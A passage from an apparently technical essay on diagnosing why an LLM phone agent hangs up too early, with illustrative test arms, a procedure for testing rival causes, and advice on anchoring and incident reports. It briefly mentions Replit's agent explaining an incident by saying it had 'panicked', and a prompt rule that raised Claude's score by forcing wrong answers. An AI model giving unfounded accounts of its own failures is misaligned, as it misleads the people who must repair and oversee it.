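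Too little reasoning is a plausible rival explanation in this case. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 sometimes stopped too early with minimal reasoning, and gives similar advice for GPT-5.1 with reasoning set to "none", the setting HOAi used with its later model. OpenAI suggests telling the agent to "only finish the call once the user has confirmed they're done". This instruction is almost the same as Lai's rule, but OpenAI offers it to compensate for a lack of reasoning, not to correct a faulty clause.

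More arms can separate the two explanations. Each column gives the hang-ups HOAi might see in 100 runs if that explanation were the main one (illustrative numbers):

| Arm | The clause about thanks | The lack of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 70 | 70 |
| Lai's rule added | 5 | 5 |
| Clause deleted, no rule added | 8 | 66 |
| Reasoning effort raised to "low", prompt unchanged | 61 | 9 |
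| Equally emphatic rule on another subject added | 69 | 68 |

The first two arms can't distinguish between the explanations. The last arm tests whether any forceful new rule makes the agent more careful. If hang-ups fell to 15 in that arm, the content of Lai's rule would matter less than it seems. The deletion and the extra reasoning might both work, for instance if the model misreads the clause only when it doesn't reason first. HOAi could then choose between them by comparing the delay that reasoning adds to a call with the risk of editing the prompt.

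A failed fix doesn't prove the diagnosis wrong either. Ma, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4's edits often contained a useful idea that was poorly worded, since rephrasing the edited prompts usually improved them further. The models receiving the prompts were also bad at following new instructions. In most tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed a simple added instruction, such as to include the word "Alright", less than 30% of the time. Current models follow instructions far better, but it is still worth trying two or three wordings of a fix before rejecting the diagnosis.

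Even when a fix works, the cause matters because the fix may have side effects and the same cause may produce other failures. The rule against answering "unknown" raised the overall score but required Claude to answer every undecidable puzzle incorrectly. Similarly, a ban on hanging up can keep callers on the line after they have finished. And if the agent misapplies conditions because it doesn't reason first, a rule about thank-yous won't help when it misreads the conditions for transferring a call.

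### A procedure for testing explanations

The developer first reproduces the failure and measures its rate, then:

1. Writes down at least one suspected cause before asking the model.
2. Asks a fresh copy of the model, in a new conversation, for several rival causes.
3. Requires a quoted passage or a named setting for each cause, and a prediction that could turn out wrong.
4. Tests the causes, starting with the cheapest tests.
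5. Records every result, including the refuted causes.

A request for step 2 could read:

> Below are a system prompt, its tool definitions and settings, one call that went wrong and three similar calls that went well. In the failed call, the agent hung up before the caller had stated a request. Give four different possible causes, at least one of them outside the system prompt. For each, quote the exact text or setting involved, or write "not in the log". Then describe one change that should lower the failure rate if this is the cause and not affect it otherwise.

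The successful calls are included because a passage that also appears in them can't by itself explain the failure. *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) builds an optimiser on this idea, grouping each set of failures with nearby successes so that the model has to identify where good behaviour turns into bad.

The results for HOAi might look like this (all illustrative):

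| Suspected cause | Quoted evidence | Test | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The description of endCall says to hang up after thanks | A sentence from the description | Search for the sentence | The sentence is there | Not found, so dropped |
| Speech-to-text lost part of the caller's reply (the developer's own idea) | Not in the log | Listen to the recording | The caller says more than "Thank you" | Nothing more, so refuted |
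| The clause about thanks | "thanks you and has no more questions" | Delete it, 100 runs | At most 35 hang-ups | 8, so supported |
| The lack of reasoning | Reasoning effort "none" | Raise it to "low", 100 runs | At most 35 hang-ups | 61, so refuted as the main cause |

Checking a quotation takes seconds and rules out explanations that rest on text the model made up. The prediction has to include a number, because even a drop from 70 to 68 would confirm "hang-ups will fall". Models are unreliable at predicting the effect of edits to their own prompts, so a confident prediction isn't evidence that the model has identified the cause.

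If the failure has one cause and the tests are reliable, the expected cost is lowest when the developer starts with the test that has the highest ratio of probability to cost. Ordering the tests by cost alone can waste money on unlikely causes. Suppose one cause has a 50% chance of being right and costs $10 to test, while another has a 20% chance and costs $1. Testing the cheaper one first costs $1 + 0.8 × $10 = $9 on average, compared with $10 + 0.5 × $1 = $10.50 for testing the likelier one first.

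The record of refuted causes is useful to colleagues and in the next request to the model. From the second round onward, more than half of GPT-4's criticisms in Ma, Wang and colleagues' experiments repeated points it had already made about the same prompt. Including the refuted causes and their test results in the request should reduce this repetition. Each entry should also give the model and prompt version, because a cause that HOAi has ruled out for GPT-5.4 might be real for the next model.

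### Anchoring and leading questions

A model's first explanation stays in the conversation and can influence everything it writes afterwards. Li and Li measured a related effect in model-written proofs. When Qwen saw its own failed proof, it copied that proof exactly in 16.6% of new attempts, and a specialised prover did so in 60.8%. When the models saw a failed proof of a different theorem, they reproduced their own earlier proof in only 0.6% and 1.6% of attempts, respectively. The size of the effect may differ for explanations, but the result is a good reason to request all the rival causes in one answer, or in separate conversations, instead of asking "What else could it be?" after the first explanation.

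Developers also anchor on the explanation they read first. After reading a fluent account of the clause about thanks, a developer will tend to think of tests for that clause and may never listen to the recording. Writing down a rival explanation before reading the model's answer takes a minute and makes this less likely.

The wording of the question can also steer the answer. "Why did you misread the rule about thanks?" assumes that there was such a rule and that the model misread it. In *MyMentorLLM* (2026), a simulation of psychotherapy training, models playing trainees diagnosed a patient, received feedback from a mentor and then diagnosed the patient again. The smallest model gave up a correct diagnosis in 12% to 16% of sessions, a mid-sized one in 4.8%, and most larger ones almost never. Larger models may therefore resist a wrong suggestion fairly well, at least when they have already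 reached the right answer, but a model debugging a trace often hasn't reached one.

HOAi can test how far an explanation depends on the question. It could ask one fresh copy of the model why the prompt caused the hang-up and another why the speech recognition did. If both explanations are equally confident, neither is good evidence of the cause. HOAi could also delete the clause about thanks and ask for a diagnosis of a call that still ends too early. If the diagnosis still cites a rule about thanks, it is based on what usually goes wrong in voice agents, much as GPT-4 kept warning about "a" and "an".

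Asking a model that has more information or skill than the one that failed can help. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) compared models that got feedback on their answers with models that tried again without it. Compared with trying again, feedback from the same model changed final accuracy by anywhere from -1.2 to +8.7 points, depending on the task. Feedback from the best available teacher model raised it by 9.2 to 16.6 points.

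### When asking is not worthwhile

An explanation is useful as a hypothesis when the developer can change the suspected cause, the failure recurs often enough to measure, and testing takes less effort than continuing to guess. HOAi's hang-up meets all three conditions.

Asking the model is much less useful when the cause lies outside its context, as when the provider sends a request to the wrong server. The model may still name such a cause if asked for causes outside the prompt, but it has no evidence for or against it, and the developer will learn more from the code and the server logs. Sometimes the failures are evidence of a cause outside the prompt. After two successful prompt changes on HotpotQA, FAPO's diagnosing model attributed the remaining errors to limits of the document search, which further prompt edits were unlikely to fix. A developer can test this explanation by supplying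 the right document.

If the failure won't recur, nobody can test an explanation by re-running the request. A plausible explanation may then do more harm than none, because it can lead people to stop looking for the cause. It is more useful to ask the model what the log would need to contain to distinguish the possible causes next time. HOAi might learn that it should save when the caller began to speak, which would show whether the "Thank you" came before the agent finished its question.

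If a prompt has only ten rules, deleting each in turn may take less effort than writing a good diagnostic request. The team can also release a harmless rule without knowing the cause of the failure if the rule passes evals for both early hang-ups and overlong calls, as long as nobody later presents its success as proof of what went wrong.

### Incident reports

This mistake is most likely to last in an incident report, because other teams use the report to decide what to repair and few of them will repeat the investigation. If they read "The agent misread the rule about thanks", they will review the wording of their prompts. If the real cause was the reasoning setting, their agents will keep the fault. Replit, for instance, could not have worked out its repair from its agent's statement that it had panicked.

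For the illustrative hang-ups, HOAi could instead write: "The agent hung up in 70 of 100 runs of the saved request, and in 5 of 100 after we added a rule. We have not established the cause." If it had also run the request without the clause, it could add that hang-ups fell to 8, and name the clause as a cause for that request and model. HOAi can put the model's own explanation in the investigation notes, labelled "untested", with the exact question and the model version.
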